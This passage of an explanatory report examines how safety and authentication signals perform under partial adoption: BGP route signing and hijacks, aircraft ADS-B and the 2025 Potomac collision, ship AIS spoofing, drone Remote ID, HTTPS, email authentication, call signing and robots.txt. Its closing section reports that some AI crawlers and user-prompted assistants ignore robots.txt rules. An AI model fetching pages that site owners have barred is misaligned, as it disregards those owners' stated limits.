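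Adopters were still vulnerable because they had to accept unsigned routes to stay in contact with networks that hadn't adopted. In one of the study's examples, a web-hosting company has a signed route to a large provider, which it pays to use. An attacker announces a false, unsigned route that reaches the company through a neighbour it doesn't pay. The company takes the cheaper route and drops the signed one. Lychev and colleagues call this a protocol downgrade attack. Because of such attacks, adoption by all 13 of the largest providers and their smallest customers, together a fifth of all networks, improved those networks' security by less than 0.2 points under the two more popular rules.

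In the simulation, wider adoption of path signing could even do harm. A Polish internet provider was safe at first because the real route was shorter than the false one. Then its supplier adopted path signing and switched to a longer, signed route. The real route now looked longer than the false one, and the Polish provider, which checked no signatures, sent its traffic to the attacker. Such cases were fairly rare. More often, a network that hadn't adopted path signing benefited because its supplier had.

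The operators were describing what they would do, and nobody has been able to check whether they would do it. *Securing BGP ASAP*, by Furuness, Morris and colleagues, reports that BGPsec is not in use on the real internet. *BGPsec* (2025), by APNIC, the internet address registry for Asia and the Pacific, reports that none of the five regional registries could publish in their hosted repositories the certificates that BGPsec routers need. Operators could set up their own repositories, but few go to that trouble for a system with no other users.

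### Why more networks sign than check

Origin checking has done much better, at least in signing. Madory (2024), in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, reported that signed records for the first time covered most routes for IPv4, the older type of internet address. By 26 July 2026 they covered 67% of all routes, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past*.

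Checking lags well behind the publishing of signed records. APNIC (2026) put checking at 26.6% worldwide in March, when signed records covered about 60% of routes. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) attributes the gap to the burden each task places on the network that does it. Publishing a record is easy and carries little risk, but a network that checks may discard genuine traffic, and its customers will complain to it regardless of who made the mistake.

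Discarding routes that contradict their signed records can cut off legitimate traffic. More than 6,000 routes contradict their records on any given day, and Li's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* traces over 96% of them to misconfiguration. Often a company leases out some addresses and forgets to update the record. In other cases, a firm that shields websites from attack announces its customers' addresses as its own. A contradicted record, like a missing one, is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Li found that discarding these routes left 3.1% of the affected address blocks unreachable from at least one of the networks tested. Another effect was that 18.5% had their traffic rerouted, frequently around the services meant to protect them.

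Indonesia waited to block bad routes until most routes were signed. Its internet registry ran workshops, emailed members about their unprotected routes and approached some individually, which raised route signing from under 1% in 2021 to over 90% in 2026. When coverage reached 89% to 90%, the national exchange, where nearly 800 networks swap traffic, began discarding routes that contradicted the signed records. APNIC says that by then the risk of letting in bad routes outweighed the risk of losing good ones. Because the exchange is a gatekeeper, a party that many others must pass through, networks with faulty records had to fix them to keep their traffic flowing.

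China moved faster by doing the work centrally. Between April and July 2026, its national registry raised the share of signed routes from 4% to 81%, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. A single record for China Mobile's main network grew from 69 entries to 19,975. A few large organisations could do in weeks what thousands of separate ones might have put off for years. But signing routes is easier than checking them, and the increase doesn't mean that Chinese networks now check the routes they receive.

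Large networks also matter on the checking side. *RoVista+* (Chung, 2026) measured this by announcing some addresses and then giving one checking server at a time a record that contradicted the announcement. Networks that relied on that server and discarded bad routes lost contact with the addresses. Of 21,827 networks, 1,127 did their own checking, but 2,942 had full protection. Much of the difference comes from large providers that filter for everyone downstream. When Comcast discarded the test route, 94 networks lost contact at the same moment.

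One well-placed adopter protects many networks that have done nothing, which is a stronger form of the clustering effect. Kentik finds that routes contradicting their records rarely spread to more than a third of the internet, because so many major networks reject them. In the 2013 simulations, the largest providers achieved almost nothing because they preferred signed routes only when convenient. With origin checking, they discard routes that contradict the records, so their customers never receive them.

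### What partial checking hides

A hijacker can capture a customer network's traffic even if the customer never receives the false route. Suppose the customer's provider correctly discards the hijacker's announcement. The customer then receives only the genuine route and sends its traffic that way. But a network further along doesn't check announcements, has accepted the hijacker's, and passes the traffic to the hijacker. If no network checked, the false route would at least have appeared in the customer's own tables, where monitoring software could have raised an alarm.

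*Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely example from early 2025. The network operator SEACOM discarded a false route to some of SingNet's addresses, but its traffic to those addresses passed through TI Sparkle, a network that had accepted the route. The diversion lasted throughout the two-month study.

The paper also estimates how often this could happen, using a map of the internet on which 7,275 of the 77,600 networks filtered out bad routes. (That count probably includes many networks whose providers do the filtering for them.) It considers hijacks in which the attacker announces a small part of the target's address block. These are especially effective because routers follow the most specific route they have. Without filtering, 98.6% of these hijacks would succeed. With those networks filtering, 41.9% would succeed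 visibly to the victim and another 14.1% would succeed unseen.

When about a tenth of networks do the checking, the attack success rate falls from nearly 99% to 56%, but victims can't see a quarter of the attacks that still succeed. Chen and colleagues point out that these hidden attacks would also have worked without checking. Partial adoption does, however, make them harder to notice and investigate.

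The hidden risk grows at first and then shrinks as more networks take part. Across all types of hijack, it was 10.5% in October 2023, when about 1% of networks checked, and 14.5% in March 2025, when about 10% did. In the model, it falls to 10.1% if another tenth of networks take part, and almost disappears above 40%. Early adopters of a signal may therefore need extra monitoring until adoption is well past halfway to that level.

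### A design that works before everyone joins

Attackers can also switch to a lie that the check doesn't cover. Furuness and colleagues simulated attackers who name the true owner as the origin of a route and claim to be its neighbour, the same lie as in the 2013 study. In the simulations, this lie attracted traffic from about 30% of networks, regardless of how many checked origins. When the target's address block is too small to split, it attracts more traffic than an ordinary hijack at today's level of checking.

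A newer scheme, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), counters this lie and suits partial adoption. Each participating network publishes a signed list of the providers it buys its connections from. If an attacker claims to be the target's provider but isn't on the target's list, any network that checks the list can reject the route, but not if the route arrives from the checking network's own provider. An attacker can evade BGPsec by leaving off the signatures, since everyone will then treat the route as an ordinary unsigned one, but omitting information doesn't defeat ASPA because the target supplies the evidence.

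In the simulations, ASPA did far better than BGPsec at partial adoption, even when none of the largest providers took part. The simulations slightly overstate the protection because they assume that the target has published its list and that every network already checks origins. Adoption is still low but growing quickly. About 0.5% of networks had published a list in early 2026, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026), and Ipregistry reports 2.54% for late July.

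Attackers can evade ASPA by inventing a longer path through networks that haven't published lists of their providers. This becomes their best option once adoption approaches 20%, but the longer path attracts less traffic because networks prefer short routes.

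## Aircraft, ships and drones: mandates with exemptions, silence and false signals

The United States never made V2X radio compulsory, but beacons did become compulsory for aircraft, large ships and drones, so we can see which dangers remain after a mandate takes effect.

### What aircraft must broadcast

Aircraft use Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft with ADS-B Out gets its position from GPS and broadcasts it at least once a second, along with its altitude, speed and other data. Ground stations pass the data to air traffic controllers. Aircraft with ADS-B In can also receive it directly and show nearby traffic on a cockpit screen or a tablet. Some versions of ADS-B In also give spoken alerts, such as "Traffic, two o'clock, high, two miles, descending" (Wagner, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*).

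Since 1 January 2020, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required ADS-B Out in most controlled US airspace, including around the busiest airports and above 10,000 feet. It encourages ADS-B In but doesn't require it. The FAA allowed two radio frequencies, and its ground stations translate between them, so aircraft on either frequency can see each other when a station is in range. Without this translation, the two frequencies could have split aircraft into two groups, as rival radios split cars.

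The exemptions cover balloons, gliders and other aircraft built without an electrical system, as well as government aircraft on sensitive missions. Controllers can also tell a pilot to stop transmitting. According to the FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an aircraft that never enters the designated airspace does not need the equipment, and the owner of an unequipped aircraft can ask permission to make a single, non-routine flight.

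The FAA measures compliance by checking the quality of the broadcasts its ground stations receive. Since early 2022, its monitoring software has been able to limit accuracy checks to the airspace where the rule applies, according to *ADS B Equipage and Quality Performance*, a US paper published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. AOPA, an association of American private pilots, reported that in March 2020, two months after the mandate began, 10,475 of the 129,736 equipped civilian aircraft (8%) had performance problems. The share had not improved in six months, and it was more than 18% among experimental and light sport aircraft.

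AVweb's *ADS-B Enforcement* warns that pilots and controllers may not notice these faults, and that a common cause is a transponder (the radio that sends the signal) returning to its default settings after a repair. Pilots can request a free report on their own broadcasts, but checking the quality of received signals is a poor way to find an aircraft that isn't sending any.

### The Washington collision

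On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The NTSB investigated for a year and published its findings in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

The Black Hawk was on a training flight for one pilot's annual evaluation with night vision goggles. It was flying south along the river on a published helicopter route with a ceiling of 200 feet. The jet was approaching the airport's main runway from the south when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead. They agreed, which meant turning across the helicopter's path.

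About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about a jet "circling" to runway 33, but the crew didn't hear the word "circling" because of poor radio reception. The instructor pilot replied almost immediately that the jet was in sight, and took responsibility for staying clear of it. Five airliners were approaching in the dark, each visible only as a point of light, and the NTSB believes the instructor had picked out the wrong one. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter had pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of the instruction.

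The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B Out. The law exempted the flight because the military considered its route and landing sites sensitive, and the brigade's procedures prohibited crews from broadcasting on missions. The procedures also prohibited crews from changing transponder modes in flight (McKenny, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*).

The crew seems to have tried to broadcast anyway. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony that includes the investigators' full analysis, NTSB chair Homendy reports that the transponder switched modes about eight minutes before the crash, as the helicopter headed towards the busy airspace. It should have broadcast ADS-B Out in the new mode, but it didn't because somebody had configured it wrongly, probably when the Army installed it in April 2023. The helicopter had never sent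 an ADS-B signal with that transponder. Seven other Black Hawks in the same battalion hadn't sent one since 2023 either, and the Army hadn't noticed.

The transponder was also transmitting the wrong aircraft address because of a faulty factory solder joint. This caused no harm that night because no other aircraft nearby was using the same address. But if the settings had been corrected, the beacon would have worked while broadcasting a false identity.

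The NTSB found that the helicopter's silent beacon did not contribute to the crash. Controllers could still see the helicopter on radar, and its transponder answered radio queries. The jet had no ADS-B In, so its pilots could not have received the broadcast even if the helicopter had sent it.

### How much warning the pilots could have had

The jet did carry an older system called TCAS, which queries nearby transponders and so works with aircraft that have no ADS-B. The NTSB compared the TCAS warning with the warning other equipment would have given.

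| Source of warning | Time before collision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B In with spoken alerts, on the jet | 59 seconds, then 35 | Not fitted |
| Traffic app on the helicopter crew's tablets | 48 seconds | Probably unseen and unheard |
| Conflict alert in the control tower | About 26 seconds | Controller asked whether the helicopter could see the jet |
| TCAS on the jet | 19 seconds | Crew heard "Traffic, traffic" |

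TCAS can also issue instructions to climb or descend, but its designers blocked them below 900 feet on descent to avoid false alarms near the ground. The pilots therefore heard only a general traffic warning. They were busy lining up with the runway and had been trained not to manoeuvre on such a warning alone. They saw the helicopter about a second before impact.

ADS-B In would have given the jet's crew much more information. In the NTSB's simulation, the first alert, "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending", came 40 seconds before the TCAS warning. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports Homendy's view that the collision would have been avoided if both aircraft had had ADS-B In. The NTSB formally found only that the jet's crew could have acted earlier. That caution seems right, because the helicopter's lights blended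 into the lights of the city until about ten seconds before impact. But with nearly a minute's warning of traffic low and straight ahead, the crew could at least have asked the controller about it.

The tablets show even more clearly how a signal can fail. The jet was broadcasting correctly, and the helicopter's pilots had an app that could show it. But they probably had the tablets strapped to their thighs, so checking them meant looking away from the instruments and the river. Their helmets could not play the app's audio, and the cabin was too loud to hear it otherwise. Of the five links a safety guarantee needs, only the last failed, since a pilot who doesn't notice an alert can't act on it.

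The tower's alert had a similar problem. It sounded so often for aircraft in no danger that it was audible in the background of 18 radio transmissions in the half hour before the crash. According to research cited by the NTSB, an estimated 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisance alerts.

### The other causes

The NTSB mainly blamed the airspace and the people managing it. The FAA had placed a helicopter route so close to the approach to runway 33 that a helicopter flying at the route's maximum altitude over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below a landing jet. The FAA could not show that it had done the required annual reviews of the route. Controllers had suggested moving the route after a near miss in 2013, but it stayed where it was. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on this route and a connecting one came within 500 feet of an airliner 348 times.

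To keep traffic moving, the tower relied heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters that night, although the tower had enough staff to split the job. The Army hadn't made sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be, and the helicopter's probably read about 100 feet too low. Its crew likely thought they were under the 200-foot ceiling when they hit the jet at 278 feet.

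The NTSB cited the lack of effective cockpit warnings as a contributing factor, along with the FAA's failure to act on earlier recommendations, including one to require ADS-B In. As recently as November 2024, the FAA had told the NTSB that its existing ADS-B rules were adequate. A better beacon system might well have saved the 67 people who died, but a safer helicopter route would have saved them without depending on anyone's equipment.

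### The proposed law

On 7 December 2026, congressional negotiators agreed on a compromise bill, the ROTOR Act. Walsh's *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026) reports that aircraft already required to have ADS-B Out would also need ADS-B In by 31 December 2031. The requirement would include military aircraft, private aircraft and small business jets. Larger passenger aircraft would need equipment built into the cockpit. IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026) adds that some operators could get up to two more years to install the built-in equipment and some special and experimental aircraft would be excluded.

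The bill would also narrow the military's exemption from broadcasting. Special missions would keep it, but routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would not. The Black Hawk's evaluation flight would probably not have been exempt under this wording. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) says the FAA would have to review the exceptions every year, and auditors would compare how often agencies used them before and after the change. These checks matter because an exemption that only its users monitor can easily grow, as seems to have happened around Washington.

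As of 8 December, Congress had not passed the bill. Its sponsors expected to attach it to a larger year-end package, possibly the one funding the government. The Senate had passed its version in December 2025 and the House had passed its own in April 2026, but they disagreed for months, particularly about the military. A deal in November covered only civil aviation. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the Air Line Pilots Association welcomed the deal but wanted receivers built into the cockpit. The unused tablets in the Black Hawk strongly support the union's position.

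Even if the bill passes, the wrongly configured transponders would need a separate fix. The NTSB asked the military to check at least once a year that each aircraft is transmitting and using its own address. The Army had tested the transponder after installing it, but the test did not detect that it wasn't transmitting.

### Ships that don't appear on the map

Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed by VHF radio. It sends these every few seconds when the ship is moving and every three minutes at anchor. Less often, it sends details such as the ship's name, size and destination, some of which the crew types in. A standard AIS unit on a large ship receives as well as transmits, so shipping largely avoided the problem of aircraft that broadcast but can't receive. Satellites and shore stations also collect the signals,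 and tracking websites publish them.

International rules require AIS on passenger ships, on cargo ships of at least 300 gross tonnage making international voyages, and on other cargo ships of at least 500. Warships are exempt. Rules for most fishing boats vary a lot by country; the European Union requires AIS on fishing vessels longer than 15 metres. A captain may also switch AIS off when broadcasting would endanger the ship. Many did so in the Red Sea because the signal that helps others avoid a ship could also help Houthi forces target it, a risk similar to the one behind the Army's exemption.

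No one can measure compliance by counting AIS signals, because some ships send none. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues instead used radar and optical satellite images of the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 (*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Nature, 2024). Radar satellites can detect a metal hull at night and through cloud, even if the ship sends no AIS signal. Machine-learning models identified the vessels, estimated their lengths and classified them as fishing or non-fishing.

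The researchers then compared the detections with AIS records. If a ship had broadcast shortly before and after the satellite passed, they calculated where it should have been when the image was taken and looked for a match. They classed vessels with no match as untracked. By this measure, 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels and 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessel activity were missing from public tracking data.

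Fishing vessels could be missing from the public tracking data without breaking the law. Many of the three quarters that were missing had no duty to carry AIS, some report to their governments through private systems, and some may have broadcast without any receiver picking up the signal. The satellites also miss most small boats and much of the open ocean. Still, the study shows that a voluntary or patchy signal can badly distort the overall picture. Public tracking data suggested that Asia and Europe had similar amounts of fishing, whereas the images showed about seven fishing vessels in Asia for every one in Europe.

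Deliberately switching off AIS seems less common than never broadcasting at all. In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, Welch and colleagues (2022) looked for long gaps in the signals of fishing vessels that normally used AIS, in places where reception was good enough to pick them up. They found more than 55,000 suspected cases of crews switching AIS off between 2017 and 2019, hiding up to 6% of those vessels' activity. The two studies covered different waters, so their percentages can't simply be subtracted. The hidden activity may still matter more than its share suggests, because the gaps were concentrated where crews had something to hide, such as at the edges of other countries' waters. Some crews were probably just keeping good fishing spots from competitors or avoiding pirates.

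### False positions

Tankers carrying sanctioned oil have a reason to send false positions rather than go silent, because a gap in a ship's track attracts attention. AIS messages have no digital signature, and a crew can feed the transmitter an invented position. The ship then appears to be waiting at sea while it loads oil somewhere else.

In 2023, New York Times journalists found that the tanker Cathay Phoenix was loading at the Russian port of Kozmino while its AIS signal placed it off Japan. In December 2025, US forces seized another tanker, the Skipper, off Venezuela. BBC Verify reported that the ship's signal had placed it at an Iraqi oil terminal that July, but the terminal had no record of a visit. Kpler, a cargo-tracking company, concluded that the Skipper had loaded at Iran's Kharg Island.

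In both cases, investigators exposed the false signal by comparing it with evidence the crew didn't control, such as satellite images and port records. Individual cases can't show how common the practice is, because analysts only learn about the fakes they catch. For enforcement, a falsified position is worse than silence, because a plausible track discourages the investigation that a missing signal might prompt.

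Ships can also send false positions without any intent to deceive by their crews. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, interference with satellite navigation disrupted the reported positions of nearly a thousand ships a day around the Gulf, according to Windward, a maritime data company. Digital signatures would not have helped, because each ship's equipment would have signed the wrong position as if it were correct.

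### Drones and the police

Remote ID is the American beacon for drones, meant mainly to let people on the ground find out who is flying. About once a second, a drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts an identifier, its position, height and speed, and its pilot's location. An older drone can carry an add-on module that broadcasts the take-off point instead of the pilot's location. The signal uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so a nearby phone with the right app can pick it up.

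The FAA's rule, issued in 2021, covers drones that must be registered, so recreational drones under 250 grams are exempt. Pilots can also fly without the signal inside fixed areas approved by the FAA, often run by model aircraft clubs. The broadcast does not include the pilot's name, but police can ask the FAA to match the identifier to a registration, a bit like looking up a licence plate. A drone pilot sued, arguing that making pilots locatable violated their privacy, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2022.

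Remote ID does little to prevent a drone from colliding with an aeroplane. The FAA bars most small drones from using ADS-B Out because large numbers could overload the frequencies, so even a pilot with ADS-B In would not normally see a drone on the screen.

Pilots were supposed to comply by 16 September 2023. The FAA delayed enforcement until 16 March 2024 because add-on modules were scarce and expensive and it had a backlog of applications for the fixed areas. The FAA can count registered drones and the models that makers declare compliant, but neither count measures how many flights broadcast. Both counts may also miss the drones most likely to cause trouble.

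*Drones: Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace*, a 2024 report by GAO, the congressional audit office, examined whether police could use the system. Three years after the FAA issued the rule requiring pilots to send the signal, the local, state and tribal police GAO interviewed knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. An officer who received a signal still needed the FAA to supply the owner's name. The FAA was working on an interface to give police that information quickly, but had no plan or timeline for finishing it. GAO recommended that the FAA make one and give police better guidance.

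During a wave of reported drone sightings over New Jersey in late 2024, the FBI received more than 5,000 tips, of which only about 100 seemed worth pursuing. Federal agencies concluded that people had seen a mix of lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. Remote ID could in principle identify the compliant drones if somebody with a receiver was close enough. It could not identify a light that sent no signal, which might be a noncompliant drone but was far more likely to be an airliner or Venus. Remote ID broadcasts are also unsigned, and freely available software can make a cheap radio board broadcast signals for drones that do not exist.

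### Five failures with different remedies

Regulators can mistake these failures for one another because several look the same from outside. The Black Hawk had both a lawful exemption and a broken transmitter. The exemption made the fault harder to notice because nobody expected a signal.

| Failure | Example | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful exemption | Military flights near Washington, small fishing boats | Narrower exemptions, with outside review of their use |
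| Broken equipment | Eight Black Hawks with no ADS-B signal | Regular tests of what the equipment actually sends |
| Deliberate silence | Fishing crews switching off AIS | Radar or images that don't need the crew's cooperation, and penalties |
| False data | Tankers reporting invented positions | Comparison with independent evidence |
| Missing or unusable receivers | The jet without ADS-B In, police without access to names | Receivers built into the work, with training |

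Stricter rules about carrying a beacon would mostly help with the exemptions. They wouldn't help a jet that can't receive the signal, or stop a crew from faking its position, since that crew already has the required equipment on board. The lack of receivers is the easiest gap for a party to close on its own, and American Airlines has already fitted ADS-B In receivers to more than 300 of its Airbus A321s without a mandate. But a receiver can only show what others send or a ground station relays, so the airline's pilots still have to watch for other aircraft by eye.

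## Who enforces a signal online: web encryption, email, telephone calls and crawler rules

On the internet, whoever receives a message can often penalise a missing signal at once, by showing a warning or refusing delivery, whereas an aviation regulator must first find the aircraft that aren't broadcasting. Web encryption became nearly universal partly because browser makers were willing to penalise sites that lacked it. Signals are less widely used in email, and less widely still in telephone calls. The rules that websites set for crawlers, programs that automatically collect web pages, still depend mostly on crawler operators choosing to follow them.

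### Web encryption

HTTPS is the encrypted version of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages. When a browser opens an HTTPS page, it checks the site's certificate, which shows that whoever runs the server controls the domain name in the address bar. The browser and the server then agree on a secret key and encrypt everything they send. Over plain HTTP, anyone who controls the network between them, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can read or alter the page.

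Until 2015, most site owners had to buy a certificate and install it by hand, so many sites that didn't take payments went without one. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, opened to the public that December and made certificates free and automatic. Its software gives the site a random code to publish, checks that the code has appeared, and issues a certificate within seconds, without verifying the owner's identity or the site's purpose.

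Browser makers then made it steadily more uncomfortable to go without one. Chrome, the most widely used browser, did so in stages.

| When | What Chrome did about HTTP pages |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Labelled them "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers |
| October 2017 | Added the label whenever a user typed into the page |
| July 2018 | Labelled every HTTP page |
| 2022 | Offered a setting that asks permission before opening one |
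| Spring 2026 | Turned the setting on for users who had chosen extra protection |
| October 2026 | Turned it on for everyone |

DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* why the label wasn't enough. Users often overlooked it, and it never appeared when an HTTP address immediately redirected to another page. When it did appear, the connection had already exposed the user's data.

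*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for 30% to 45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 and 95% to 99% around 2020, then levelled off. Much of the remainder was traffic to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. No certificate issuer can confirm who owns such an address, because many routers share it. Excluding private addresses, the HTTPS share rises to nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac. Chrome exempts private addresses from the new warnings.

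The stronger warning became practical because HTTPS use was already high. In 2015, a warning before every HTTP page would have interrupted more than half of all page loads, and people would have switched browsers or learned to click through. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, reports that nearly 95% of desktop users now see no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. Once a user has approved a site, Chrome won't ask again unless the user stays away for at least two weeks.

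The effect of the warnings is hard to separate from that of free certificates, since the two arrived little more than a year apart. But Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most remaining HTTP traffic and found that many could have switched without much difficulty. They hadn't given it any attention, a problem that a visible penalty can fix.

Fraudsters also switched to HTTPS. In the second quarter of 2018, about 35% of phishing attacks, which use fake pages to steal passwords and card details, were on HTTPS sites, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2018). For *PhiShark2026*, Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026) scanned 33,387 phishing pages and 34,115 ordinary ones, and obtained certificate data for 95.4% of the phishing scans and 98.6% of the others. The presence of a certificate was therefore almost no help in telling whether a page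 was honest. Certificate data was missing about three times as often for phishing pages, though some of those gaps were probably failed scans.

A certificate's details don't help much in telling phishing sites from ordinary ones either. Let's Encrypt issued 68% of the certificates on phishing sites with their own domains, but also 38% of those on comparable ordinary sites. Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues found in *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (2026) that Danish phishing sites differed from popular sites in several ways but looked a lot like ordinary sites with few visitors.

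The certificates could still be accurate. A fraudster who registers my-bank-login.example does control that name, and the certificate confirms only that. Many users think it means more. In Google's 2021 research, only 11% of participants understood exactly what the browser's padlock icon meant, and Chrome dropped the icon in 2023. HTTPS has made snooping and tampering on the network much harder, but it was never designed to show whether the person running a site is trustworthy.

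### Email

Email's original design let anyone put any address in the "From" line. Three later standards let a receiver check it. Suppose a message claims to come from the camera shop, at camerashop.example:

1. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the shop publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiver checks whether the message came from one of them.
2. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the shop's server signs the message, and the receiver checks the signature.
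3. Under DMARC, the receiver checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line. If neither does, it looks up what the shop wants done with the message, which may be nothing, the spam folder or rejection.

The last step matters because SPF checks a return address that most readers never see. Without DMARC, a fraudster could pass that check using their own domain and still display the shop's address.

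All three standards existed by 2012, but for years many senders ignored them because their mail arrived anyway. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced rules for bulk senders, which Google defined as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. From February 2024, these senders had to use SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC record. They also had to keep spam complaints below 0.3% and offer one-click unsubscribe in marketing mail.

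Google phased in the penalties. It first returned temporary errors for a small share of non-compliant mail, then started rejecting some of it in April 2024, and tightened enforcement again in November 2025. Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer mailboxes in May 2025.

Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. EasyDMARC, a company that sells authentication tools, examined 1.8 million leading email domains and found that the share with a valid DMARC record rose from 27% in 2023 to 48% in 2025. But fewer than one in ten had a record with instructions to reject mail that failed the check. Most senders did only what Google and Yahoo had required, which was to publish a DMARC record, even one that requested no action against failing mail.

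Spammers can authenticate their own domains as easily as anyone else. In 2004, the security company CipherTrust found that more spam than legitimate mail was passing SPF checks. Cloudflare, which runs security services for websites and email, reported in 2023 that 89% of the unwanted messages it detected passed at least one of the three checks. Authentication makes it harder to impersonate the camera shop, but a fraudster can still register camera-shop-offers.example and pass every check.

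The complaint limit is the part of the 2024 rules that deals with behaviour. Once a receiver knows which domain sent a message, it can count complaints against that domain and refuse its later mail. A spammer can move to a new domain, but has to start again without a reputation.

### Telephone calls

Scammers often fake the number that appears on the recipient's screen, a practice called spoofing. The United States addresses this with a pair of standards known as STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's phone company attaches a signed statement to the call, containing the number and a grade for how much the company knows about the caller. The recipient's phone company then checks the signature.

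TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives figures for each grade, based on calls received by hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus products.

| Grade | What the caller's phone company vouches for | Share of all calls | Robocalls within the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who has the right to use the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
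| C | Only that the call entered the network through it | 8.0% | 7.8% |

In total, 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share TransNexus has recorded. (The three grades add up to 47.5%, so the breakdown omits some signed calls.) Progress has been uneven, with the signed share at an 18-month low of 38.0% in September 2025, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025).

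Many calls lose their signatures on the way. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls as internet data, so if one company along the route uses older circuits, the signature disappears. The largest carriers mostly connect to each other directly, and they signed 86% of the traffic between them in 2024, according to TNS (2025), which sells call-analysis services to phone companies. Among smaller carriers, the share of signed calls fell by nearly 25% that year. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspects that some companies deliberately route calls over old circuits to remove their own names from them.

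Many unwanted calls are signed. TransNexus puts robocalls at 3.2% of all calls. Multiplying each grade's share of calls by its robocall rate suggests that at least two in five robocalls carried a signature, and about one in six carried an A. An A is still informative, since robocalls are half as common among those calls as among calls in general. But the caller pays the phone company that awards the grade. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of them. TNS (2026) reports falling confidence in the top grade.

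The total number of robocalls has barely changed since 2021, when signing became compulsory for large phone companies. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) gives a monthly figure very close to the 2021 average. That count includes calls people want, such as appointment reminders, and nobody knows how many scam calls there would have been without signing. Signing helps investigators trace calls, which matters even if the total stays the same. But it has not driven robocallers off the network, partly because they can rent real numbers instead of faking them.

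No large phone company penalises unsigned calls the way Chrome penalises HTTP sites. A company that refused all unsigned calls would block 45% of its customers' incoming calls, most of them legitimate. The FCC, which regulates phone companies, pressures them instead. Each company must submit a plan for fighting robocalls to a public database, and other phone companies may not accept calls from a company that isn't listed. In August 2025, the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from the database.

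The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) proposes making phone companies do more to check the companies that send them calls, giving the three grades legally binding definitions, and closing loopholes in the duty to sign. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers. These measures can remove a bad phone company, but they act more slowly than a browser warning and do not block individual unsigned calls.

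### Crawler rules and privacy requests

A website can publish a file called robots.txt that names crawlers and lists the pages each one should avoid. The convention dates from 1994, and nothing in it forces a crawler to read the file. The website sends the signal, but its effect depends on how the crawler responds.

News publishers began using the file heavily once AI companies started collecting their articles. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) checked about 3,200 reputable news sites and 500 misinformation sites for rules about 63 AI crawlers. It found that 60.0% of the reputable sites completely barred at least one of the crawlers, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so was 23% in September 2023.

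Those percentages measure requests, but two studies from 2025 measured whether crawlers complied. Kim and colleagues varied the robots.txt rules on a university's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Compliance fell as the rules got stricter, and some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. Liu and colleagues found that the big AI companies' crawlers generally obeyed robots.txt, although assistants that fetch a page when a user asks often did not. The results differ somewhat, but they fit together reasonably well if large companies protect their reputations while smaller operators, and those whose bots use somebody else's name, have little to lose by ignoring the rules.

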